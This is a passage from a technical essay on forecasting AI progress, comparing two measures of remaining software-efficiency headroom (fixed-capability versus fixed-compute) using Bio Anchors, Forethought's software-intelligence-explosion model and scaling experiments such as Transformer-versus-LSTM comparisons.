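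Cotra was very uncertain about the requirements. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said her estimate of training compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

Her assumptions about progress now look too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, credits her report with anticipating the AI boom but finds that it underestimated the growth of effective compute and that its median date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Her caps may also have been too low. At Anson Ho's best guess of a tenfold fall each year, six years would bring 6 OOMs, more than any of her caps. At the bottom of his range, a factor of two a year, the total would be only 1.8 OOMs, which exceeds none of them. But his estimates are for capabilities that AI already has, and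 the requirement for a transformative model may have fallen at a different rate.

### The floor

The compute needed for human-level AI can't fall forever, however good software becomes. Forethought gives the example that a single GPT-4 forward pass is certainly too little compute to train such a system. Similarly, for running a model, it says no software could make a basic calculator perform as well as a top human expert.

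OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but a rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. A typical network performs about two FLOP per parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A network using half a trillion parameters would therefore perform 1e12 FLOP per token, which an H100 chip could do in about a millisecond. If the floor is above 1e12 FLOP and the brain shows that 1e24 is enough, the best software needs an amount between the two. From a start of 1e28 FLOP, *D* at human level would then be more than about 4 OOMs and less than 16.

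That range is too wide to be much use, and it is hard to narrow. One approach is to start from the calculation of 1e24 FLOP, which multiplies the compute needed per second by an amount of experience, and ask how far software could reduce either. For example, if the best software could run on 1e13 FLOP per second and needed only a tenth of a lifetime's experience, it would reach human level with 1e21 FLOP, 7 OOMs below 1e28. But Carlsmith's estimates do not show how little compute per second would be enough, and nobody knows how little experience would be.

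Forethought also reports an estimate of how much less training compute could match the brain. It uses DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, derived from experiments on language models, that a network makes the best use of its training compute when it learns from about 20 tokens per parameter. If synapses are like parameters, the brain has about 1e14 parameters but takes in only about 1e9 pieces of data, one a second for 30 years. By this standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it learns from, and a much smaller network could match it by learning from more. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that this would save 4.5 OOMs of training compute, reducing the requirement for human level from 1e24 to about 3e19 FLOP.

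Taken literally, the calculation implies that an ordinary language model trained with 3e19 FLOP would match a person. PaLM was trained with almost 100,000 times as much compute and did not match a person. The saving could still be real if brains follow a similar rule but get more out of each piece of data than language models do. Forethought calls the extrapolation naive and warns that the best balance between size and data could be completely different for a brain.

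## The most capability a fixed amount of compute could give

In a software intelligence explosion, the software improves while the chips stay the same. A lab would use those chips to train the best model it could, and would have little reason to keep rebuilding its old model with less compute. The relevant measure is therefore *K*∗(*C*), the highest capability that the best software can reach with *C* FLOP.

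Even with constant hardware, *C* can fall if training runs get shorter. Forethought points out that long runs would hold up a lab whose research was speeding up. In one version of its simulation, the length of a training run halves whenever the speed of software progress doubles. If progress became eight times as fast, each run would last an eighth as long, and a budget of 1e28 FLOP would shrink to about 1.3e27. This reduction is less than one OOM, and Forethought finds that shortening the runs barely changes the results.

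The natural unit for this measure is capability, and most of the trouble with it comes from converting capability into OOMs.

### Why it could exceed fixed-capability headroom

Forethought thinks *D* at human level could be much smaller than *U*, for two reasons. Reaching human level will always take some minimum amount of compute, which limits *D*. Capability above human level has no known limit nearby, so better software could keep getting more capability from the same compute.

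A floor on training compute certainly exists, but how much it matters depends on how high it is. If software efficiency could improve by 11 OOMs, the middle of Forethought's range of 6 to 16, an AI that took 1e28 FLOP to train could be matched with 1e17 FLOP, which one H100 chip performs in 100 seconds. That is very hard to believe, although nobody has proved it impossible. But 11 OOMs could instead mean that 1e28 FLOP would produce a model that the starting software could match only with 1e39 FLOP, which no floor on training compute rules out.

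Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that *U* is larger than *D*. If the two curves are parallel, *U* equals *D* however high they go. For *U* to be larger, the curves must move apart as capability rises. This requires either that the best software gains more from extra compute than today's does or that today's software stops improving at levels the best can still reach, and the existence of a floor implies neither.

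### Does capability keep rising?

The main reason to think the limit is far off is that the brain looks inefficient. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a mind at least as powerful as a human one could run on fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain can take only about 100 steps in sequence while it recognises something, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence every second. A fast serial machine can simulate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not true in general, so a brain must use far more operations than necessary for some tasks. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient.

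If he is right, software could be at least 2 OOMs more efficient than the brain. However, his argument is about matching human ability with fewer operations when running a mind, not when training one. It supports a high ceiling on capability only if the saved operations could be used to increase capability. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied that he would not bet on human-level AI arriving with software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Karnofsky limited this to AI built in the coming decades and left open what is possible in principle.

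On some tasks, greater intelligence may soon stop improving performance. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the example of weather forecasting, where the number of data points limits the accuracy of any long-range prediction. Predictions of how societies behave may be limited in the same way, in which case a superhuman AI might have only a small advantage over people. The paper adds that the existence of such limits doesn't imply that people are close to them.

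Fixed hardware could also make the gains level off. Forethought suggests that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, including algorithms that work only at that scale. With no new scales to explore, this source of progress would run out. To account for this, Forethought lowers its estimate of the returns to research from about 3 to 1.7. Methods that need more than *C* FLOP to work don't raise *K*∗(*C*), so progress made while compute was growing may overstate what remains at a fixed budget.

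### What today's methods would do with more compute

At a budget of 1e28 FLOP, a *U* of 16 OOMs means the starting software would need 1e44 FLOP to match the best software. That is a thousand times Cotra's estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. To translate this into capability, Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. It acknowledges that this assumption could be too aggressive, because good data may become expensive, or too conservative, because new designs may scale better.

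In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argues against this kind of extrapolation by applying it to the past. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed task every 2 to 3 years. Over the 15 years from 2006 to 2021, that is a factor of 32 to about 180, and Yudkowsky uses 50. He argues that if software had simply become 50 times more efficient, the methods of 2006 with 50 times the compute should reproduce anything deep learning could do in 2021. They should also play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He finds this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with several layers.

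Yudkowsky offers no measurements of how the old methods would have performed, but the objection reveals a gap in the evidence. Cotra based her halving times mainly on image classifiers matching a 2012 model. The old software had already reached that level, so those halving times can't show how it would have performed at higher levels.

Cotra distinguished two kinds of progress in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective. One is the steady improvement of architectures and learning algorithms, for which she estimated halving times. The other is a breakthrough that takes training a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Such a breakthrough can't be usefully measured in OOMs, and neither can *U* if reaching the best software requires one.

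Even if enough compute makes any task possible, and *U* is therefore finite, *U* can still be uninformative. *Biological Anchors* mentions that a program could play Go by searching every possible line of play. A full-sized Go board has about 1e170 legal positions, so a program that looked at each of them once would need well over 100 OOMs more compute than AlphaGo. We learn almost nothing from that number about how well AlphaGo plays.

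### The reply from smooth trends

Yudkowsky's essay started a long online argument, which *Biological Anchors* summarises. Carl Shulman replied that growth in compute had driven most progress, partly by letting people develop software suited to bigger machines. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm benefits from more compute only within a certain range, above which returns fall steeply. On his view, new algorithms are better mainly because their range extends further, and progress stays smooth because researchers find a new method around the time returns to the old one fall. Kosoy thought it suspicious that a single smooth relation would persist across very different algorithms.

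Events since then favour the smooth trend. Astral Codex Ten finds that by early 2026 no paradigm change had upset the forecasts in the way Yudkowsky expected. The scaling laws had mostly held, and a multiplier on compute still worked as a measure of better software. It counts only two kinks in AI's history so far, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one around 2024, when models began to use more compute while answering.

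This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can forecast progress in effective compute, but a much weaker defence of *U*. The trend follows the best software of each year, so it shows each method only at the scales where that method worked. It would look just as smooth if each method had flattened soon after those scales. If Xu is right, methods do tend to flatten this way, and the compute that today's software would need to match the best possible software could be astronomical.

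In chess, the measured gain from better software depends on the standard of play. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern engine, and found that modern software could have won that tournament with about 50 times less compute. He wrote that old algorithms basically can't be scaled up to match the standard of play reached by 2015. Two decades of progress therefore saved about 1.7 OOMs of compute at the 1995 standard, but there is no sensible figure for the saving at the 2015 standard. Charlie Steiner argued in the same discussion that software could change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 OOMs, and that this change would be much less predictable than improvements in hardware.

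### Does any evidence set an upper bound?

Forethought's estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning is the product of guesses about several improvements. One guess is that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm would give a factor of 3 to 30. When the paper came out, a critic asked in an online discussion why the factor was not 300, or 3 million. The critic found no argument in the paper that ruled out such numbers, and worried that readers would mistake the simulation's formality for evidence.

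Tom Davidson, one of the paper's authors, conceded much of this. He said the factor was a catch-all for improvements the rest of the list had missed, and that he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the numbers, then had others review them. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range, which would put more probability on very large intelligence explosions. The paper now says that some of its factors are "plausibly even bigger than our upper estimate".

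But Davidson said the paper did contain evidence. He noted that the returns to research may already be below one, in which case progress would soon slow down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that estimates of these returns fall on both sides of one and rest on very imperfect data. In any case, low returns would stop progress short of the limit without showing where the limit is. Davidson also cited the estimated gap between AI and human learning, but that bears on *D*.

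His comparison with history is more relevant. A gain of ten OOMs would exceed the total efficiency gains in many technologies and be comparable to those in computer hardware. Forethought adds that Epoch AI found a gain of 2 OOMs in three years for models at the level of GPT-2, and no examples of much larger gains. Another participant pointed out that this measures how much less compute a fixed capability came to need, where one would expect less room for improvement. Davidson accepted that this weakened the case against a high upper bound, and said he knew of no data on how much more capability a fixed amount of compute came to give.

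Physics doesn't supply a bound either. Davidson estimated that computers could become about 6 OOMs more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Yudkowsky gave a similar figure, putting the brain a factor of half a million from the thermodynamic limit. Both figures describe the energy each operation takes. Software headroom depends instead on how many operations a mind needs, which Landauer's limit doesn't constrain.

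The upper bound mainly affects the chance of the most extreme outcomes. Davidson reran the simulation with the upper bound on gains beyond human learning raised from 10 to 16 OOMs. The chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one hardly changed, while the chance of compressing more than ten years into one rose from around 15% to about 25%.

### No agreed scale above human level

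Stating the answer in units of capability would avoid the extrapolation, but nobody has a scale that reaches far enough. Forethought represents capability as a single number that measures how good an AI is at AI research. A different measure could change which software counts as best. For example, with 1e28 FLOP, a lab might be able to train a model that is outstanding at mathematics or one that is outstanding at biology, but not one that is outstanding at both.

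The Epoch Capabilities Index pools results from many benchmarks, so it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. It can show how much a given increase in compute has raised capability so far. But a test separates models only if their scores differ, and the index can't place a model that gets everything right. Extending it far above human level would take problems that people can't solve but whose answers they can check. Mathematics has such problems, because a computer can verify a proof that no person could have found, but many other fields don't.

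Converting a large capability gain on an index into OOMs also requires the extrapolation that the index was supposed to avoid. Even if the trend stayed linear, a gain of 3.9 units on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would correspond to between 8.5 and 14 OOMs, given the paper's range of slopes.

Another approach extrapolates from differences between people. Forethought cites an estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might bring far more AI copies, each thinking faster. By the same estimate, each AI might surpass the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median expert. Forethought also discusses raising human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. However, IQ scores rank people against a population, and fewer than one person in ten billion would score 100 points above average, so there is no group of people on which to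 check what such a score means.

Forethought's simulation instead measures the value of a smarter AI by the number of extra copies that would speed up research equally. This seems to fail for an AI so capable that no number of ordinary researchers could replace it. Davidson responds by comparing neighbouring levels of ability and chaining the results together. If one standard deviation of ability speeds up research by 1.5x, he assumes that each further standard deviation does too. That could overstate the speedup if extra intelligence stops helping with research problems, or understate it if the smartest researcher in the world finds ideas that no one before could have found.

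Small differences in the estimated speed-up per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective training compute become very large over many OOMs. Davidson's median assumptions imply that ten times the effective training compute makes research about 4 times as fast. Another of his calculations, based partly on a survey of AI researchers, gave 2.2 times. Over 10 OOMs, the first figure compounds to a speed-up of about a million times and the second to about 2,700 times.

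## What measured progress shows about the two measures

Nobody can run the best possible software, but researchers can compare one generation of software with the next. Both measures describe past gains if older software replaces "now" and newer software replaces "best". They agree on an improvement if it reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, because the two curves are then parallel. Most studies measure the reduction at only one capability level or compute budget, so they can't show whether it was the same at others.

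### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The oldest estimates hold a capability fixed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. This measurement is unusually clean because the task and the required score never changed, but it covers only one modest level of performance.

Anson Ho and colleagues published the standard estimate for language models in 2024. They collected hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating performance to compute and date. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the compute needed for a given performance fell by almost 3x a year, or 22,000x in total (4.3 OOMs). Parker Whitfill has criticized the equation for assuming that all labs have equally good software at any given time. The labs with the most compute may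 also have the best software, so the equation can attribute the effects of one to the other. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho calls this criticism potentially devastating, because the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

More recent work separates catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the increase in the highest capability available with a given amount of compute as software improves. They are the historical counterparts of *D* and *U*. Catch-up progress is much easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how old software would have performed at a scale where nobody ran it.

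The two measures can move at different speeds. Catching up is faster once a strong model exists, because developers can use its outputs to train smaller ones and competitors know that the capability is within reach. But if old methods gain very little from more compute at the frontier, better software there could be equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

Catch-up was very fast between 2023 and 2025, according to a calculation that combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with an average of ten benchmarks from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of scores, the calculation fits a line over time to the compute of the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute fell by 16x a year at the median score, and by 57x a year in an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI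 Benchmarks* tried a similar method and got a median of about 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 400x.

Some of the lines rest on only two or three models, and the rates at individual scores range from 2x to 30,000x a year. One critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable, and also suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers had made up for inefficient software with a great deal of compute. When a later model needs less compute than one of these, the difference may only show that another lab's software was already better. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 with a similar score and, by the estimates, far less training compute, which a week of research can't explain. However, removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B leaves the median at 16x and lowers the weighted average only to 44x. The critic accepted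 this and agreed that catch-up is much faster than 3x a year.

The comparison also leaves out the compute used to run the models. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed the older model with about an eleventh of the training compute (7.8e23 FLOP against 8.6e24). But the newer model reasons before it answers, and it generated about 60 million tokens on the ten benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the apparent saving in training compute therefore comes from using more compute to run the model. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on these benchmarks.

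### What the same compute buys later

Evidence at fixed compute is scarcer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Epoch AI used the relationship between training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate that the improvement was equivalent to increasing compute by 2x to 5x a year, or roughly 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs over five years.

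This is an estimate of past fixed-compute gains, and its weak point is the curve for the old software, which should show how GPT-3's own methods would have performed with more compute. But the models used to draw the curve probably differ in software as well as compute. If the larger ones also had better software, the curve is too steep, and the estimate understates how much compute GPT-3's methods would have needed. The estimate may also err in the other direction if the new model learned from a larger model's outputs, because the compute for its own training run is then only part of what produced the result.

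An experiment can avoid the problem with the old curve by training new models with old software. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, better data raised software efficiency 12x and better recipes raised it 3.7x. If the two factors multiply, software efficiency rose about 44x in six years, or 1.6 OOMs. The experiment covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and 1e19 FLOP is about a millionth of the compute used in the largest training run of 2023.

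Evidence from AI companies covers much larger scales but is less controlled. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP, and that many used considerably less. This figure includes post-training. If the largest training runs had grown from 1e25 FLOP in 2023 at their historical rate of 4.2x a year, they would have reached about 7e26 FLOP by 2026. Some of Anthropic's models therefore advanced the frontier with much less compute than the largest runs would have used on that trend.

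But compute could still have changed below the ceiling, and the statement covers most, not all, of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the largest models may have used more compute. He also speculated that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Anthropic model. If so, some of the progress was catch-up within a single company. Stating the gain in OOMs would also require knowing how much compute Anthropic's older software would have needed to match the new models.

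OpenAI has published how its pretraining loss has changed over time, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on code from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The change in loss over time combines the effects of better software and larger training runs, so calculating either measure of remaining efficiency also requires the compute used for each model.

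The table converts the estimates that do separate software from compute into yearly rates.

| Comparison | What it holds fixed | Period | Saving in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet | Capability | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Predicting text equally well | Capability | 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| Catching up on ten benchmarks | Capability | 2023–2025 | 16x to 57x |
| gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | Compute | 2020–2025 | 2x to 5x |
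| Recipes and data, by Patel and Han | Compute | 2019–2025 | 1.9x |

The fastest rate in the table is for a fixed capability, but this is only weak evidence that *D* has been larger than *U*, because the rows cover different years, tests and developers. The catch-up figure includes reasoning models, while the experiment by Patel and Han includes only pretraining. A fair test has to compare the same two methods at several scales.

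### The Transformer's growing lead

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments that trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same web text, with each design tuned separately. The models were tiny by current standards, ranging from 1.6 million to about 30 million parameters. To predict text equally well, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3e16 FLOP.

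The gain therefore quadrupled while compute grew thirtyfold. No model can predict text perfectly, so part of the loss is unavoidable. The paper estimates this part at 1.9. According to its fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the rest of the loss for a Transformer but only 14% for an LSTM. The curves move apart as capability rises, which is the condition for *U* to exceed *D*.

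These results allow estimates of both measures for a real improvement. One example is a hypothetical lab that has spent 3e16 FLOP training an LSTM and then learns about the Transformer.

- **The same capability.** The lab could match its LSTM with 26 times less compute, a gain of 1.4 OOMs.
- **The same compute.** It could spend 3e16 FLOP on a Transformer. Between the two measurements, the gain rose by about 0.42 OOMs for each OOM of LSTM compute. If that continued, an LSTM would need about 8e18 FLOP to match the new model. This is 270 times the lab's budget, or 2.4 OOMs.

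*U* is then about 1.7 times *D*. The fitted curves are closer to parallel and give a ratio of 1.4, which would make *U* about 2 OOMs. In the worked example with human-level AI, this ratio was *b*, the number of units of capability the best software gained from each tenfold increase in compute. The two ratios for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM fall on either side of the case where *b* was 1.5.

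Most of the other changes in the experiments barely affected the slope. The paper compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four improvements made since 2017. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the remaining loss by nearly the same percentage for both, and the fitted curves give a ratio of *U* to *D* of only about 1.04. Replacing SGD, an older training procedure, with the standard AdamW gave a 1.87x efficiency gain and also had little effect on the slope. Either measure is adequate for improvements like these.

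The saving can also shrink and then grow as compute increases. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model and comparatively little into more data (Kaplan scaling). DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which replaced it, increases model size and data at the same rate. The paper assumes the Chinchilla rule is correct and derives a formula for the compute saved by switching. The formula gives about 2.6x at 1e16 FLOP, 1.1x at 1e18, 1.2x at 1e20 and 7x at 1e23. For this improvement, a lab working at 1e16 FLOP would have found *D* larger than *U*, a lab working at 1e21 would have found the opposite, and neither could have predicted the other's result by extending its own trend.

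Mixture-of-experts models save computation by sending each token through only some of their parts, but the evidence on how much they save is harder to interpret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* drew on earlier studies and assumed a gain of 2x at every scale. Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains, which increase with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates 7x at 1e22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* estimates 20x at 1e20 FLOP. But the larger estimate is for the smaller scale, so the size of the gain is unclear.

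### 4.3 OOMs or 2.2

When inventions save more compute at larger scales, a few of them can look like a steady stream of inventions as models are scaled up. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew 10x a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between the two releases, yet the models have fairly similar designs. Better data could explain part of such a gain, and applying the same few inventions at ever larger scales could explain another part.

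*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the efficiency gain over the LSTM reached 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, as the largest training runs in its data grew to about 2e23 FLOP. The switch to a Transformer with Kaplan scaling contributed 846x, and the Chinchilla rule nearly 10x. But Forethought reports that the same improvements amount to only 155x if compute stays at 1e18 FLOP.

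The gains are 21,400x (4.3 OOMs) and 155x (2.2 OOMs). Both compare the software of 2025 with the LSTM, but they measure the distance between the curves at different scales. Over eight years, the larger gain means that efficiency doubled about every 7 months, and the smaller gain means that it doubled every 13 months. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer. Forethought notes that without it, the doubling time at 1e18 FLOP would be vastly longer.

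The larger figure depends on a long extrapolation. The experiments used at most 1e18 FLOP, and those with LSTMs less than 1e17, but the paper extends the results to about 1e23. A sensitivity analysis varied the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% either way. This changed the estimated total for 2012 to 2023 from 3,360x (the abstract gives 6,930x) to between 485x and 35,860x, even with the curves held to their measured values at 1e16 FLOP. When the curves could also shift at small scales, the range was 17x to 2.16 million x.

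The LSTM's slope is especially doubtful, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. Removing a single standard setting, dropout, reduced a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, which is a large change. According to the paper, more thorough tuning might reduce the Transformer's lead or alter how it grows. The experiments also left out data improvements and reasoning training. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't easily explain. It thinks better data is the likelier cause.

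Data could change the slope. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* mentions research which found that selecting training examples well enough makes errors fall faster with scale than they usually do. The gain from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the main method behind reasoning models, may also depend on scale, because a model learns from the problems it solves and small models may solve few of them. Forethought thinks this training probably helps large models more, but knows of no study that measured its gain as a function of compute.

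The choice of older software also affects how much scale dependence distorts an estimate. Relative to an LSTM, the efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to grow by 63% a year as training runs get larger, even though its design hasn't changed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the growth at zero relative to an ordinary Transformer, because it assumes that the gain is 2x at every scale.

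AI companies probably compare new software with software that is only a year or so older. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how this affects the measured gain, using a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 software would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3x. If the company used its 2026 software to train a model with only 1e25 FLOP, the 2025 software might need 2.5e25 FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5x.

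Both calculations hold compute fixed, one at 3e25 FLOP and the other at 1e25. The smaller budget is the better guide to a software intelligence explosion, in which compute hardly grows, but the two results are close because compute only tripled between the models. Both years' software already includes the Transformer, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM no longer inflates the estimate. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress roughly this way, and concludes that scale dependence is a real but small reason to expect slower progress when compute stops growing.

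### Distillation and data filtering

Some improvements help less at higher levels of capability. Distillation is the clearest case, because a lab can't use it to go beyond its best existing model. If that model (the teacher) took 1e25 FLOP to train and an equally good student takes 3e23 FLOP, *D* at the teacher's capability level is about 1.5 OOMs, while *U* at 1e25 FLOP is zero. The new curve starts far to the left of the old one and rejoins it above the teacher's level.

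Distillation could therefore explain some of the difference between the fast catch-up rates and the slower rates at fixed compute, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. They may not have succeeded, because developers often don't disclose whether a model learned from another. Synthetic data, or training text written by AI, makes it even harder to separate distilled models from others. A strong model can write textbook-like explanations that help a weaker one learn, and some of that text might also help a later model surpass the model that wrote it.

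It makes sense to include distilled models in a study of catch-up, because a company trying to match a competitor will use whatever teacher models it can get. But including them in a study of the best possible software understates the compute required, because the compute used for their teachers isn't counted.

Data filtering may also help less as compute grows. A small training run uses only part of the available text, so choosing the best part is valuable. A larger run may use up the good text and benefit from the rest. If the best policy at large scales is to filter nothing, as the paper that Forethought cites claims, filtering has a *D* above zero at low capability and a *U* of zero at a large budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* mentions a result more favourable to filtering, from a comparison of web datasets at 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP. The comparison's developers claimed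 that their own filtered dataset was worth 10x, although most common datasets were within 3x of one another. That is a substantial gain at moderately large scales, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would persist at 1e26 FLOP.

### From past improvements to the limit

Some measured gains grow with scale and others shrink, but the Transformer's gain, the largest of those tested at several scales, also grows most clearly. On that evidence, *U* has been larger than *D* for improvements in how models learn to predict text. If the best possible software differed from today's as the Transformer differs from the LSTM, 4 OOMs of fixed-capability headroom would correspond to between 5.6 and 6.9 OOMs at the starting budget. If it differed only as a modern Transformer differs from an early one, they would correspond to about 4.2 OOMs.

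There is little reason to think the ratio for one architecture change applies to all future improvements. It comes from models with at most a few tens of millions of parameters, and the Chinchilla example shows that a saving can shrink over two OOMs of compute and grow over the next five. Predicting text is also only part of what makes an AI capable. Nobody has measured a comparable ratio for reasoning training, which may account for much of recent progress.

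The history is also a biased sample because compute grew throughout it. A method that saves more at larger scales becomes easier to notice as training runs grow. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scales. Methods that help only small models attract less interest when every leading lab is about to train a larger one. Researchers may therefore have left many improvements at small scales undiscovered. The curve for the best possible software would include these improvements, which would narrow the difference between *D* and *U*.

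Another argument suggests that the difference could be larger than in the past. Forethought describes the possibility that each new scale of compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, so the methods available at 1e32 FLOP might be unlike anything that works at 1e27. Its analogy is the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. If this is right, past gains at small scales are a poor guide to the possible gains at large ones. The analogy supports larger possible gains at larger scales but gives no estimate of their size.

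Davidson asks AI companies to publish a comparison in which they train new software with the previous generation's compute. Repeating it at several compute budgets would show whether the gap between this year's curve and last year's is growing at the scales that matter now. It would not show the slope of the curve for the best possible software, which depends on methods that nobody has found.

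## How published figures mix the two measures

Nobody can measure the best possible software, so any estimate of the remaining room for improvement has to combine smaller estimates. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden did this in August 2025 for Forethought's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion. They start from ASARA, their term for AI that can fully automate AI research. They estimate that its training is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less efficient than human learning, and that human learning is another 4 to 10 OOMs from the limit, for a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

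The estimate of 2 to 6 OOMs holds capability fixed. It comes from comparing ASARA's training compute, 1e28 FLOP in the central case, with the 1e24 FLOP used in a human lifetime of learning. The estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs is meant to hold compute fixed. Davidson and Houlden interpret it as a range for the limits "upwards", and add in a footnote that the limits downwards could be much smaller.

### When the two parts add up

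Gaps between curves can be added if they are all measured at the same level of capability. This requires a curve for human learning, showing how capable a learner with the brain's methods would become with more or less compute than a lifetime provides. At any given level, the gap from ASARA's curve to the best possible curve is the gap from ASARA's curve to the human curve plus the gap from the human curve to the best possible one.

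To get the fixed-compute headroom at a budget of *C*, one has to measure both distances at *K*∗, the level the best software reaches with *C*:

*U*(*C*) = log10( *N*(*K*∗, ASARA) / *N*(*K*∗, human) ) + log10( *N*(*K*∗, human) / *C* )

Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 OOMs can be the formula's last term if they apply at ASARA's budget of 1e28 FLOP. (The paper doesn't specify a budget, and a human lifetime would suggest 1e24.) But their 2 to 6 OOMs are the gap between ASARA and human learning at human level, while the formula uses the gap at *K*∗, which is far higher. The sum is right if the gap is the same at both levels, which means that ASARA's methods and the brain's would need the same multiple of extra compute to get from human level to *K*∗.

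The total is sensitive to how much capability a learner with the brain's methods gains from each tenfold increase in compute, relative to ASARA's software. One unit of capability here is what ASARA's software gains from each such increase. At the midpoints, 4 and 7 OOMs, the best software uses 1e28 FLOP to reach a level for which the learner would need 1e35 FLOP, or 11 tenfold steps beyond a human lifetime. If the learner also gains one unit per step, that level is 11 units above human. ASARA's software would need 1e39 FLOP to reach it, so the headroom is 11 OOMs, the sum of 4 and 7. If the learner gains 1.5 units per step, the headroom is 16.5 OOMs. If it gains half a unit, the headroom is 5.5 OOMs, which is less than the 7 OOMs that were supposed to be only part of the total. At that level ASARA's software needs less compute than the learner, so the gap between them is subtracted from the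 total.

Nobody knows how the brain's methods would scale, and the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM shows that it isn't safe to assume two methods have the same scaling slope.

### Seven factors beyond human learning

Davidson and Houlden reach their figure of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude by listing ways learning could be more efficient than human learning and multiplying the gains. Three of the factors improve the data, and four improve on the brain's methods.

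| Factor | Estimated gain | Where the number comes from | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10x to 100,000x | Chinchilla rule | Capability |
| Little of the data is relevant | At least 3x to 10x | Hours of relevant study in a day | Either |
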